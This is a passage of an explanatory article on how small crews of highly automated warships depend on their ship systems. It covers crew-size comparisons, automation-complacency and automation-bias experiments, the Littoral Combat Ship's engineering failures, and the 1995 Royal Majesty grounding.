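# How crews of small, highly automated warships rely on their systems, and what happens when those systems fail

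## Small warships, their integrated systems and the AI on board

On a small, highly automated warship, software and remote controls do much of the steering, engine monitoring, damage detection and sorting of radar contacts that sailors once did by hand, so a few dozen people can take the ship to sea. Singapore, Sweden, Japan and the United States all operate ships with unusually small crews for their size or task. These crews depend on automation to do the work and to warn them when something is going wrong. If it fails, the same few people have to notice, work out what still functions and take over.

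Most of the well-documented failures happened on larger ships or in a land-based missile battery, with software that engineers had written rule by rule. How far those cases apply to a ship with 23 people aboard depends on which systems the ship has and who monitors them.

Navies have wanted smaller crews for decades, mainly because people are expensive. The Office of Naval Research's *Reduced Ship Manning* reports the findings of a mid-1990s US Navy panel, which put manpower-related expenses at about 60% of the budget. The panel concluded that the obstacles to cutting these expenses were habit, policy and distrust left by earlier attempts at automation, not technology. It also found that foreign navies had done better by designing ships for small crews than by cutting crews on existing ships. For Japan today, a shrinking pool of recruits is a more pressing reason to reduce crews than expense.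 In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the engineering consultancy BMT, Frizell and Weir (2024) add that smaller crews expose fewer sailors to attack.

### Crew sizes

Singapore's Littoral Mission Vessel, a coastal patrol ship, has a baseline crew of 23, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Fact Sheet* (2015). The patrol vessel it replaced had well under half the displacement, but Pioneer's *Littoral Mission Vessel Fleet Complete & Mission-Ready* says the older ship needed a crew of about 30. Sweden's Visby-class corvette carries 43 people, according to *Visby-class corvette* by Saab, its builder.

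Other lean-manned ships are larger. Japan's Mogami-class frigate has a crew of about 90, compared with about 200 on the country's conventional destroyers, according to Naval News in *Japan Commissions 10th Mogami-class Frigate ‘Nagara’* (2026). The War Zone gives a crew of 220 for the Asagiri class, which the Mogami class will replace. Singapore's planned Multi-Role Combat Vessel is larger still, at 8,000 tonnes with a crew of fewer than 100, and Singapore's Ministry of Defence, in its *Fact Sheet* (2025), expects deliveries from 2028. By comparison, the Royal Australian Navy's *HMAS Anzac (III)* lists a crew of 177 for a frigate that entered service in 1996.

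The US Littoral Combat Ship has two rows in the table because its core crew grew. The U.S. Navy's *Littoral Combat Ship Class (LCS) Info* gives a core crew of 40 for the Freedom variant, plus specialists for each mission and an aviation team. USNI News (2016) reported that the navy moved to 70 core sailors and 23 for aviation, and Navy Times (2023) reported more than 90 aboard.

| Ship | Displacement, tonnes | Crew | Tonnes per person | Source for crew |
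|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littoral Mission Vessel, Singapore | 1,250 | 23 | 54 | Singapore's Ministry of Defence |
| Visby class, Sweden | 650 | 43 | 15 | Saab |
| Littoral Combat Ship, Freedom variant, as designed | about 3,500 | 40 (core only) | 88 | U.S. Navy |
| The same variant in 2023 | about 3,500 | more than 90 | under 39 | Navy Times |
| Mogami class, Japan | about 5,500 | about 90 | 61 | Naval News |
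| Multi-Role Combat Vessel, Singapore (planned) | 8,000 | under 100 | over 80 | Singapore's Ministry of Defence |
| HMAS Anzac, Australia (1996–2024) | 3,600 | 177 | 20 | Royal Australian Navy |

The tonnes-per-person column divides each ship's displacement by the number of people aboard. It is a crude measure, because navies quote displacement on different bases and a helicopter adds its own people whatever the size of the ship. It still helps distinguish ships whose crews are small because the ship is small from ships that have few people for their size. The Visby is in the first group, with more people for its size than the old Anzac had, while the Mogami, a large ship, is in the second.

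When a crew has to take over from a failed system, the number of people probably matters more than the ratio. If a crew of 23 splits into two watches, 11 or 12 people are on duty at any time, and they have to cover the bridge, engines and radar and fight any fire.

### What runs the ship

The bridge system handles steering and navigation. On a Mogami, four people stand a normal bridge watch: the officer of the deck (who is in charge of the ship's movements), a helmsman, a radar operator and a lookout. A conventional Japanese destroyer has seven or eight. Two electronic chart displays have replaced paper charts, and digital logs have removed the need for a sailor to write them up. A single joystick controls both the steering gear and a sideways thruster in the bow, so one person can dock the ship. Singapore's Ministry of Defence plans to go further on the Multi-Role Combat Vessel, with two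 people on the bridge instead of five and one in the engineering control centre instead of four.

The integrated platform management system (IPMS) monitors and controls the engines, electrical power, pumps and valves from a few consoles. *Enabling Lean Manning through Automation* (Chilcott and Kennedy, 2018) describes how one supplier, L3 MAPPS, builds it. The control logic runs on small computers close to the machinery, each controlling one section of the ship. If the network between them breaks, each section can still perform its critical functions. Operators send commands from on-screen diagrams of the pipes and machines. Chilcott and Kennedy both worked for the supplier and give no failure rates or workload measurements, so their paper is good evidence of how such a system is put together but not of how well it performs. They concede that the crew of a lean-manned ship is "more dependent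 on the control and automation system" than a larger crew.

An IPMS can also let a ship run with nobody standing watch beside the engines, which engineers call unattended machinery space operation. A duty engineer carries a pager while doing other work, and there are alarm panels in the cabins and recreation spaces. Anyone working alone near dangerous machinery has to reset a timer at intervals or an alarm sounds. Merchant ships have worked this way for years, but most warships have not, because navies size their crews for battle and so already have enough people to stand watch. Chilcott and Kennedy name the Dutch Holland-class patrol vessels as an exception and think light frigates could do the same.

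The combat management system merges data from radars, cameras and other sensors into one picture and links that picture to the weapons. Its operators sit in the combat information centre. On the Mogami, the centre has a 360-degree wall display, 18 consoles and two large touch tables, according to Naval News' *Japan Commissions Ninth Mogami-class Frigate ‘Natori’*.

A data network joins the three systems, and on some ships it also connects to the shore. The Littoral Mission Vessel can send data on the condition of its machinery and combat systems to a centre on land, where specialists look for anomalies and plan repairs. The ship also combines the bridge, the combat information centre and the machinery control room in one Integrated Command Centre. Singapore's Ministry of Defence says in its *Fact Sheet* (2020) that this improves the handling of defects, fire and flooding. That is plausible,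 since a navigator and an engineer in the same room can talk to each other. But it also means that most of the people who might notice a fault are together in one room, away from the machinery.

### A change of speed

Suppose the officer of the deck orders an increase from 12 knots to 20. The order then passes through a system like the one Chilcott and Kennedy describe, which works roughly as follows, though details differ between ships.

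1. The helmsman pushes a lever forward. The lever moves no cable or valve; it sends an electrical demand for more power.
2. The software checks which console has control of propulsion at that moment. Engineers call this the station in control, and a demand from any other station has no effect.
3. A controller near the engines converts the demand into fuel and engine speed, and on many ships into a propeller blade angle. It limits how fast the engine may accelerate. The Mogami has two diesels and a gas turbine, so a large increase can also mean starting the turbine and connecting it to the shafts.
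4. Sensors send back shaft speed, temperatures and pressures, and the displays on the bridge and in the control room change.

The helmsman watches the lever and the indicator beside it, the officer of the deck watches the ship's actual speed, and an engineer at an IPMS console watches the machinery readings. When the engine room is unattended, nobody watches the engine itself, so the crew learns of an overheating bearing only from a number on a screen or a message on a pager.

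Designers decide years in advance who will hear an alarm. Chilcott and Kennedy recommend that an alarm sound and flash only at the console that controls the affected equipment, and appear silently in a list at other consoles. When many sensors in one group go into alarm together, the software should replace their separate entries with a single group alarm, so that a burst pipe does not overwhelm the operator with messages. They also recommend that designers be able to suppress an alarm in a known harmless condition, such as low pressure in a pipe whose inlet valve the crew has closed on purpose, but warn that badly managed suppression can make the alarm ineffective.

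### A radar contact

The published details of the Littoral Mission Vessel's equipment give a fair idea of how the ship processes a contact. Its three-dimensional radar picks up an echo, and after several more echoes in a consistent line the software opens a track, a running record of one object's position, motion and assigned identity. A "fusion and identification engine", as Singapore's Ministry of Defence calls it, combines reports from different sensors and helps to identify the contact. On a warship, the evidence usually includes speed, height, route and the answer to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Failure to answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. Separate software for threat evaluation and weapon assignment then ranks the contacts by danger and matches weapons to them, from a water cannon or loudspeaker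 up to a 76 mm gun and anti-aircraft missiles.

The ministry does not say which operators carry out these steps. On warships generally, an operator in the combat information centre checks that the track is real and its identity plausible, a more senior warfare officer watches the whole picture, and the captain or a delegated officer orders the weapons to fire. A lookout on the bridge may also be able to see the contact, which provides a check that does not depend on the combat system. The US panel of the 1990s found that the posted lookout was the only position that the law of the sea protected from cuts, and the Mogami still has one.

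A contact reaches the senior officer as a symbol with a label. The system still holds the echoes, the camera image and the record of the missing IFF reply, but somebody has to look for them.

### Fixed rules, automatic control and learned models

"Automation" covers at least three kinds of software on a ship like this. A fixed rule links a condition to a response, such as sounding an alarm when oil pressure falls below a set value. Automatic control repeatedly measures a quantity and acts to keep it where the crew wants it. In Chilcott and Kennedy's example, the plants that chill water to cool a ship's equipment start and stop by themselves to keep the temperature within limits until an operator intervenes. They distinguish this from a semi-automatic sequence, such as a fuel transfer, in which an operator picks the tanks, pumps and quantity, and the software carries out that one job and stops.

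A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. Engineers might train one on thousands of hours of pump vibration, some of it recorded shortly before a breakdown, to estimate how likely a given pump is to fail. Because nobody wrote the rule that links the vibration to the estimate, the model's mistakes are harder to foresee.

Frizell and Weir define automation and autonomy a little differently. To them, automation carries out a defined process as programmed, while autonomy includes enough AI to adapt to changing conditions, learn from experience and perform a complete task. Their definition of autonomy is stricter than common usage. Many learned models stop learning once installed, and most do only part of a task.

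Frizell and Weir's scale for how much a system does, adapted from the car industry's, is more useful here. At level 0 the automation only informs and alerts. At levels 1 and 2 it manages minor or significant parts of a task while the operator stays in control. At level 3 the automation has control and the operator monitors it. Level 4 needs no monitoring but works only in selected conditions, and level 5 works in all conditions. They want designers to avoid levels 3 and 4 on warships where possible, because both can require a person to step in at short notice when the automation can't handle a situation.

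Frizell and Weir also argue against giving a whole crewed ship one number. A European Defence Agency group has produced a scale that does so, and Frizell and Weir accept that it may suit smaller vessels. It would not help much with the Littoral Mission Vessel, even though that ship is small, because a chilled-water plant that runs itself, a fuel transfer that an operator starts and a weapon choice that an officer approves are all at different levels. A designer can also create a level 3 job without intending to. In one of their examples, automation replaces two operators and one person now monitors both of their tasks. Singapore's plan for one engineer in place of four could have the same result, depending on how much of the work the software finishes by itself.

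### Which AI is in service, on trial or planned

The 2025 and 2026 material on these classes covers automation extensively but contains very little on AI as such. Naval News attributes the Mogami's small bridge team to the integrated ship-handling system and the merging of information and control functions, and adds that electronic charts and digital logs save further work. None of this requires a learned model. The Littoral Mission Vessel's identification engine, at sea since the first ship entered service in 2017, does the sort of work that people now use machine learning for, but the ministry does not state how the engine makes identifications. The ministry ordered the ships in January 2013, so rules and statistics seem more likely than a trained model, though that is a guess.

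The Multi-Role Combat Vessel is the clearest entry under "planned". Its combat management system is to have "advanced sense-making and decision-support capabilities", which could mean a learned model or a set of rules. The upgraded Mogami that Australia has ordered is due from the end of 2029 with a crew of about 92. The Royal Australian Navy attributes the small crew to "technology and automation" without giving further detail. There is nothing to enter under "on trial" for the ships of Singapore, Australia or Japan.

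Merchant shipping seems to be further along. In *Smarter Ships*, an opinion piece, former marine engineer Morgan (2026) writes that AI is already part of voyage optimisation and maintenance planning, and that systems which forecast machinery failures are increasingly common. He names no ship or product. His account fits what Chilcott and Kennedy expected in 2018, that AI would reach crewed ships as a decision aid.

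AI does not run any ship in the table as a whole, and none of these sources describes a crewed warship that is run that way. Frizell and Weir place even the "highly autonomous" warship, whose small crew still makes the key decisions, in the next 20 years. This is weak evidence about the world's navies, because it covers only a handful of classes and other ships may already carry learned models, openly or in secret.

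### Four terms for dependence and failure

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. For example, a duty engineer might stop walking through the pump room at night because the flood alarm has been quiet for months, even though the sensor sits too high to catch a slow leak. If the sensor caught every leak, it would be sensible for a tired engineer to skip that check.

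Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. An operator may report an aircraft as hostile because the system has labelled its track "hostile", even though the height reading on the same screen shows it climbing along an airliner's route. The bias can also occur when a system gives no warning, as when an officer takes no action to avoid an approaching ship because no collision alarm has sounded.

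A system in a degraded mode still works but has lost some of its functions, inputs or accuracy. Chilcott and Kennedy's separate control sections are meant for such a case. If damage cuts the network, the pumps in each section keep running, but the main console can no longer display or command all of them.

Manual reversion means taking a function back from the automation and running it by hand or with a simpler backup. If the bridge lever stops working, an engineer can go down to a panel beside the engine and set the speed there while the bridge passes orders by telephone. On a ship with 11 people on watch, this occupies one of them, and perhaps a second to handle the telephone, for as long as the fault lasts. The engineer also needs to have done this recently. Frizell and Weir expect designers to provide such fallback modes for critical systems, but warn that the ability of a reduced crew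 to use them with little experience "may be limited at best".

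## How a small crew comes to depend on automation

An engineer who takes over control of engine speed from a failed bridge lever needs recent practice, but a highly automated ship offers few chances to get it. Over the years, the crew checks the automation less often because it works, and their skill at running the machinery by hand fades because nobody needs to use it. The navy then cuts posts that have little to do, or designs its next ships without them. Eventually the remaining sailors are too few to do the whole job without automation, however alert they are.

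Sometimes a navy cuts posts before the crew has had time to get used to the machinery. Singapore did this when it designed the Littoral Mission Vessel for 23 people.

Psychological reliance on automation is a habit of attention, whereas structural dependence comes from how few people, skills and manual controls a ship has left. An engineer can drop the habit in an afternoon if one false reading from a tank sensor sends her back to checking the tank herself. But if a watch of 11 stops trusting its tank sensors, someone has to put off other work to measure the tanks by hand. A sceptical crew on a lean-manned ship may well be busier than a trusting one and no less dependent.

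Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied reliance in sessions of an hour or two with one person at a screen. The evidence for structural dependence comes from crew lists, sleep records and repairs.

### Checking a system that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. Each person kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched the system gauges and corrected faults. The software missed some faults, which the person was supposed to catch.

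*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 adults in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half of the constant group, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for the other half it caught 9. For the variable group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the only clue, a pointer that had shifted away from the middle of its gauge.

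The variable group soon caught more than 80% of the missed faults, while the constant group stayed well below that. In the 1993 experiments the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. On average the two groups had the same number of missed faults to find, so the difference came from whether the software's reliability varied. Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose software missed seven faults in every ten minutes monitored it no better than people whose software missed two. The researchers' explanation is that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and do not revise that view if the device's behaviour never changes.

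For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the software off altogether. The constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

When watching the gauges was the only task in the 1993 experiments, people were very good at catching faults the software had missed, however reliable the software was. The lapse therefore depended on having other work to do. Ships with unattended engine rooms are designed so that the duty engineer does other work.

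These figures do not apply directly to a ship. The software in the experiment missed a fault every few minutes, whereas a good flood alarm might go a year without missing one. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still limit performance with software that was 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this. Their participants also had a few hours' experience of the system, while a sailor has months to form a fixed view.

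### Missed events and wrong advice

The gauge software gave no advice, so it could mislead people only by failing to alert them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied a computer aid that also gave instructions. The full figures are in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told the students with the aid that it was fallible and that the other instruments were always right.

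| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both failures are forms of automation bias. Researchers call missing an event an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission. The students followed wrong instructions about two times in three, even though a glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate would have shown them the error. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction.

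According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without automation outperformed those with it. In Skitka's figures, that is true only for the events on which the aid gave no prompt. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the rare miss is. Every event counted the same in the experiment, but on a warship, handling eleven merchant ships slightly faster does not make up for missing one missile.

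The students also underrated the aid they deferred to. They thought it announced about 81% of events, but it announced 94%. A navy that asks sailors how much they trust a system will therefore learn little about how often they check it.

Professionals also over-rely on automation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a short review of this research, describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout the period when it was failing. Students given a similar task relied on the automation less, with about 35% using it in normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high. One would expect a similar rise under load on a small ship, where the crew is most likely to rely on the system when they have the least time to check it.

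Knowing a product well may not do much to prevent automation bias either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested its Autopilot driving software in 2016. He became so comfortable with it that he missed his exits while busy with calls and messages. Kahn and colleagues argue that system design and organisational rules contribute to automation bias, as do the user's own habits. A ship's standing orders can also contribute if they require the crew to give a reason for overriding the system but not for accepting its output.

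### Does more automation make failures worse?

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or covered later stages. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated how far the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

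When the automation worked, people performed better with more of it, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation performed worse, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the meta-analysis, call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall further. They attribute the worse performance to a loss of situation awareness, meaning that people no longer know the state of the system and its surroundings.

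The harm seemed to be concentrated at the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that compared systems on either side of that step, the figure for breakdowns was −0.90. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only six experiments made the comparison and, judging by their individual results, only two of those appear to have tested a breakdown. If the finding holds on a warship, a crew would cope better with losing software that merges radar reports into one track, which is analysis, than with losing software that chooses a weapon to use against that track.

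In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Across the four, they find little sign that the degree of automation predicts anything. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through realistic scenarios in a full simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation did not change the operators' routine performance or workload, but it improved their situation awareness. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) gives a fuller account.

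Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a proper test because of its simulation, measures and pattern of results. Neither side has much evidence from professionals on the central point. Of the four experiments without students, only one measured what happened when people went back to manual work. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect. The table in which Jamieson and Skraaning first reported the nuclear operators' results also has no figure for manual work after a breakdown. So nobody in this exchange has shown that experts avoid the lumberjack effect, and the evidence that they experience it comes mostly from students with a few hours' training, who are much less like a warship's crew than the nuclear operators are.

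Research on cars is no clearer. Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, and others did not. These conflicting findings led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to conduct a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

US aviation's incident-reporting system defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". After an accident, it is clear that the assumption was wrong, but it is harder to say whether it was unjustified beforehand.

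Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a fault does not prove an operator was complacent. Nobody can watch everything, so a sensible operator divides attention according to how often each instrument changes and how serious a missed change would be. A reliable system needs few checks, and even an operator who checks it at the best possible rate will sometimes miss a fault. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best rate and then show that people check less often than that.

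A simple calculation shows what such a standard involves. Suppose a check of the pump room costs *k* hours of an engineer's time. The flood alarm misses λ leaks per hour, and each hour that a leak goes unnoticed creates *c* hours of repair work. If the engineer checks every *T* hours, a leak runs for *T*/2 hours on average before she finds it, so the total cost per hour is

*k*/*T* + λ*cT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/λ*c*).

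Suppose a check takes five minutes, the alarm misses one leak every 1,000 hours, and an unnoticed leak makes 20 hours of work for every hour it runs. The best interval between checks is then about three hours. With a better alarm that misses only one leak every 10,000 hours, it is about nine. An engineer who gets the better alarm is therefore right to cut her rounds from every three hours to every nine. If a leak then runs for eight hours, an inquiry may well call her complacent. By this standard the inquiry would be wrong, though it would be right if she had stopped her rounds altogether.

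Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that "complacency" is one of several terms that sound like explanations but only rename what happened. An investigator infers complacency from the missed fault and then uses it to explain the missed fault, so no evidence could count against the explanation.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey accepted that complacency has to be judged against a standard, and pointed to experiments that had one. Software recorded which readings people called up before they accepted an automated diagnosis. The experimenters knew which readings were necessary to verify the diagnosis, so they could count skipped checks without waiting for an accident. People often skipped some of them. Parasuraman and Manzey also attributed complacency to how people divide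 attention between competing tasks, which makes the term much less of an accusation.

The reply answers Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity but only part of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the readings needed to verify a diagnosis are not the same as the readings worth taking the time to check.

The older experiments hold up fairly well by the stricter standard, although their designers did not calculate a best rate. In the 1992 experiment, the variable group caught more faults with no significant loss in tracking, so the constant group could probably have looked at the gauges more often with little loss in tracking too. In Skitka's study, the students without an aid missed almost nothing and followed the target just as well as those with one. However, Parasuraman and colleagues had told their participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the software would handle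 the gauges, so some of what they measured was people following instructions.

Aviation incidents suggest that competing work causes more monitoring failures than too much trust in automation does. Gawron reports that Jones and Endsley analyzed 143 incidents and found that failure to monitor was the main problem with situation awareness. The most common cause was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. If the same is true at sea, a ship with a small crew will have monitoring failures even if the crew distrusts its automation.

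### Skill loss and the ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the problem of skill in *Ironies of automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers could not automate, which are usually the hardest. The operator is left to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

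Monitoring an automatic system and taking over when it fails are both difficult for the operator. The plant's owners install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge whether it is working properly. People are also poor at watching for rare events, and their attention drops within about half an hour. Taking over is likely to require more than ordinary skill, since something unusual has gone wrong, and the operator may not have run the process by hand for months.

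Bainbridge also noticed that the loss is easy to overlook because it is delayed. The first operators of an automated plant usually learned their trade on a manual one, so they can take over when they have to, but their successors never had that practice. The same should happen on ships, since the first crews of a new class come from older ships on which people stood watch beside the engines. A navy that judges the new class by their performance will overestimate how well later crews would do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

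In her paper, she argues from experience and does not measure how fast skill fades. The laboratory work does not measure it either. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, hand it to the software for ten and then take it back. They found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control. That is reassuring about short spells on autopilot, but the experiment did not test gaps of months, such as an engineer might have between uses of the local engine panel.

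Losing manual skills is probably worse for a crew of 23 than for a crew of 177, even if each sailor forgets at the same rate. Several people on the larger ship are likely to have done a given manual job recently, but on the smaller ship it may be only one person, who could be asleep, injured or on leave.

### The case for automating anyway

The navies' main reasons for wanting smaller crews, cost and a shortage of recruits, still hold. The experiments also support the navies' case for automation, since people with working automation generally performed better than people without it.

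The evidence that automation lowers workload is weaker than the sales literature suggests. In twelve of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, participants reported how hard they were working. Their workload was clearly lower with more automation in six of these experiments, clearly higher in two, and no different in four. Skitka's students found the task equally difficult with and without the aid. In the 1992 experiments, automating one task improved people's performance on another, but the benefit mostly shrank with practice.

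The results are mixed partly because automation creates work. Somebody still has to set the system up, watch it, interpret its alarms and repair it. Kennedy (2005), in *A Human-Automation Interface Model to Guide Automation Design of System Functions*, made this point about the US Army's plans for a new family of armoured vehicles. He wrote that the designers' approach to automation changed soldiers' tasks, often in unintended ways, rather than removing them.

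Automation can reduce the work at each console, but the ship gains no spare labour if the navy cuts posts to match. If automation halves the work of the engineering watch and the navy then halves the watch, each engineer is as busy as before, and half as many people are available when the automation stops.

### The Littoral Combat Ship

The US Littoral Combat Ship is the best-documented case of a navy that relied on automation to reduce a ship's crew and then had to add some sailors back. Its core crew grew from 40 to 70. Conventional automation, rather than a learned model, controls the ship's machinery.

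The original plan relied on contractors and shore-based teams to do most of the maintenance during regular stops in port, while the crew operated the equipment and did minor upkeep. Norway has taken a similarly lean approach to crewing its frigates. This arrangement saves bunks and salaries, but it leaves much of the knowledge of how to repair the ship ashore.

The lead ship, USS Freedom, tested the plan on a deployment to Singapore in 2013. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2014 that the crew slept about six hours a day on average, against a navy standard of eight. The navy had already added ten people to the core crew. The crew lost sleep because automation still left them more work than they could do in the hours available, not because they were complacent. Tired people are worse at both monitoring and manual work.

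Five ships then had engineering failures within a year. In December 2015, USS Milwaukee lost propulsion off the US east coast after metal debris got into the oil of the gear that joins the engines to the shafts, and another ship towed her into port. In January 2016, USS Fort Worth's crew damaged the same kind of gear in Singapore by running it without enough lubricating oil. The navy blamed a failure to follow procedures. In July 2016, seawater leaked into one of Freedom's diesel engines and ruined it. Two ships of the other variant, USS Coronado and USS Montgomery, had breakdowns later that summer. The navy then halted normal work so that crews could review their engineering practice, and ordered new training for the engineers.

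Small crews were only part of the problem. The ships were new, Milwaukee's trouble began in the machinery, and crews of 200 have wrecked engines too. The navy's explanations don't describe engineers who trusted a display when they should have looked at the engine. Crew size had more effect on the circumstances around the breakdowns. Few people were free to supervise an unfamiliar procedure, and major repairs had to wait for help from shore.

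The savings were also smaller than planned. Powers's *Automation as a Manpower Reduction Strategy in US Navy Ships* uses the navy's acquisition documents to compare the Littoral Combat Ship with two classes of destroyer. Across the three programmes, automation reduced spending on crews but increased maintenance, training and support from shore. The most automated systems cost more in maintenance and training than the navy had estimated. Powers calls the results for cost and readiness mixed.

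Thirty people could be added to the core crew because a 3,500-tonne ship had room for them. The Littoral Mission Vessel has about a third of that displacement, so its navy would have much less room to add people if the crew proved too small. Its machinery is probably simpler, and it works closer to home, which makes help from shore easier to get, but only the people already aboard can respond in the first hour after a failure.

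## How a fault shows itself and why a watch misses it

A crew can respond only to a failure it knows about, and some faults are much easier to notice than others. Everyone aboard notices when the engines stop, but an engine that is short of oil may look healthy on every screen until a few minutes before it fails.

Two well-documented cases of missed faults come from civilian cruise ships, Royal Majesty in 1995 and Viking Sky in 2019. Both ships had conventional, rule-based automation. Each carried hundreds of crew, but few of them stood watch over the ship's systems. On the night Royal Majesty ran aground, an officer and two lookouts stood the bridge watch, no more people than a small warship might have there.

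### Four kinds of failure

When a system stops completely, the ship loses a whole function. The screen goes blank or the reading falls to zero, an alarm usually sounds, and anyone nearby can tell that it has stopped. Finding the cause is harder, because a tripped breaker and a blocked fuel line both stop an engine. Gauges on the machine itself can help the crew tell these causes apart.

When a system flags a partial fault, it keeps running in a degraded mode, and its display shows that it is degraded. A radar with a failed transmitter module, for example, might show a message that its range has fallen. The radar operator sees the message, but an officer who looks only at the merged picture may not. The crew could find out how much range the radar has lost by comparing it with a second radar or with a ship that the lookout can see.

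An intermittent fault, such as a loose connector, might make a bearing's temperature reading jump whenever the ship rolls. The alarm sounds, but the reading is back to normal by the time somebody checks it. Someone who has seen this happen several times is most likely to notice the fault, but the watch may change between occurrences. The alarm log can reveal the pattern, and a separate thermometer held against the bearing can show whether it is actually hot.

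A silent failure leaves the display looking normal and raises no alarm. If a fuel sensor sticks at 60%, the screen keeps showing 60% while the tank empties. An engineer who knows how much fuel the engines burn might wonder why the reading has not dropped, and one who measures the tank by hand will find the error. A learned model can also fail silently, because the software can run normally while producing wrong outputs.

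A check is independent only if the fault cannot also affect it. Two screens showing readings from the same sensor count as one check, however many people look at them.

### Royal Majesty

Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About an hour later, the cable to its satellite-navigation (GPS) antenna separated. The crew did not notice for the rest of the voyage, and the next night the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how the error spread.

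1. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning: it estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This method does not correct for sideways drift caused by wind and current.
2. The receiver chirped for one second. It then showed the letters SOL, meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and DR, for dead reckoning, on a screen about three inches high. It could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.
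3. The receiver went on sending positions to the autopilot, along with a code that marked them as invalid. The autopilot's software did not recognise the code. Its manufacturer had expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or stop transmitting.
4. The autopilot steered by these positions, and the radar display showed the ship on its planned route.

To catch bad positions, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed readings. They agreed almost exactly, so the alarm could not sound however far the ship drifted.

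The receiver showed the failure, but the autopilot and radar displays did not. The officers knew what SOL and DR meant, yet all testified that they had not seen the letters. An earlier fault may help explain why. For months the GPS signal had sometimes dropped out for a few minutes, which the crew called "chopping". This usually set off the loud alarm and made the radar map jump. The NTSB thought the officers had come to depend on that alarm instead of reading the receiver. In 1980, Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had described this pattern in aviation as primary-backup inversion, in which people treat a backup warning as their main source of information.

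The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so plotting every five minutes would have shown the same false route. The ship also had a working Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. That seems inconsistent with the size of the GPS error by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate comparisons. Somebody had also left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbour. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

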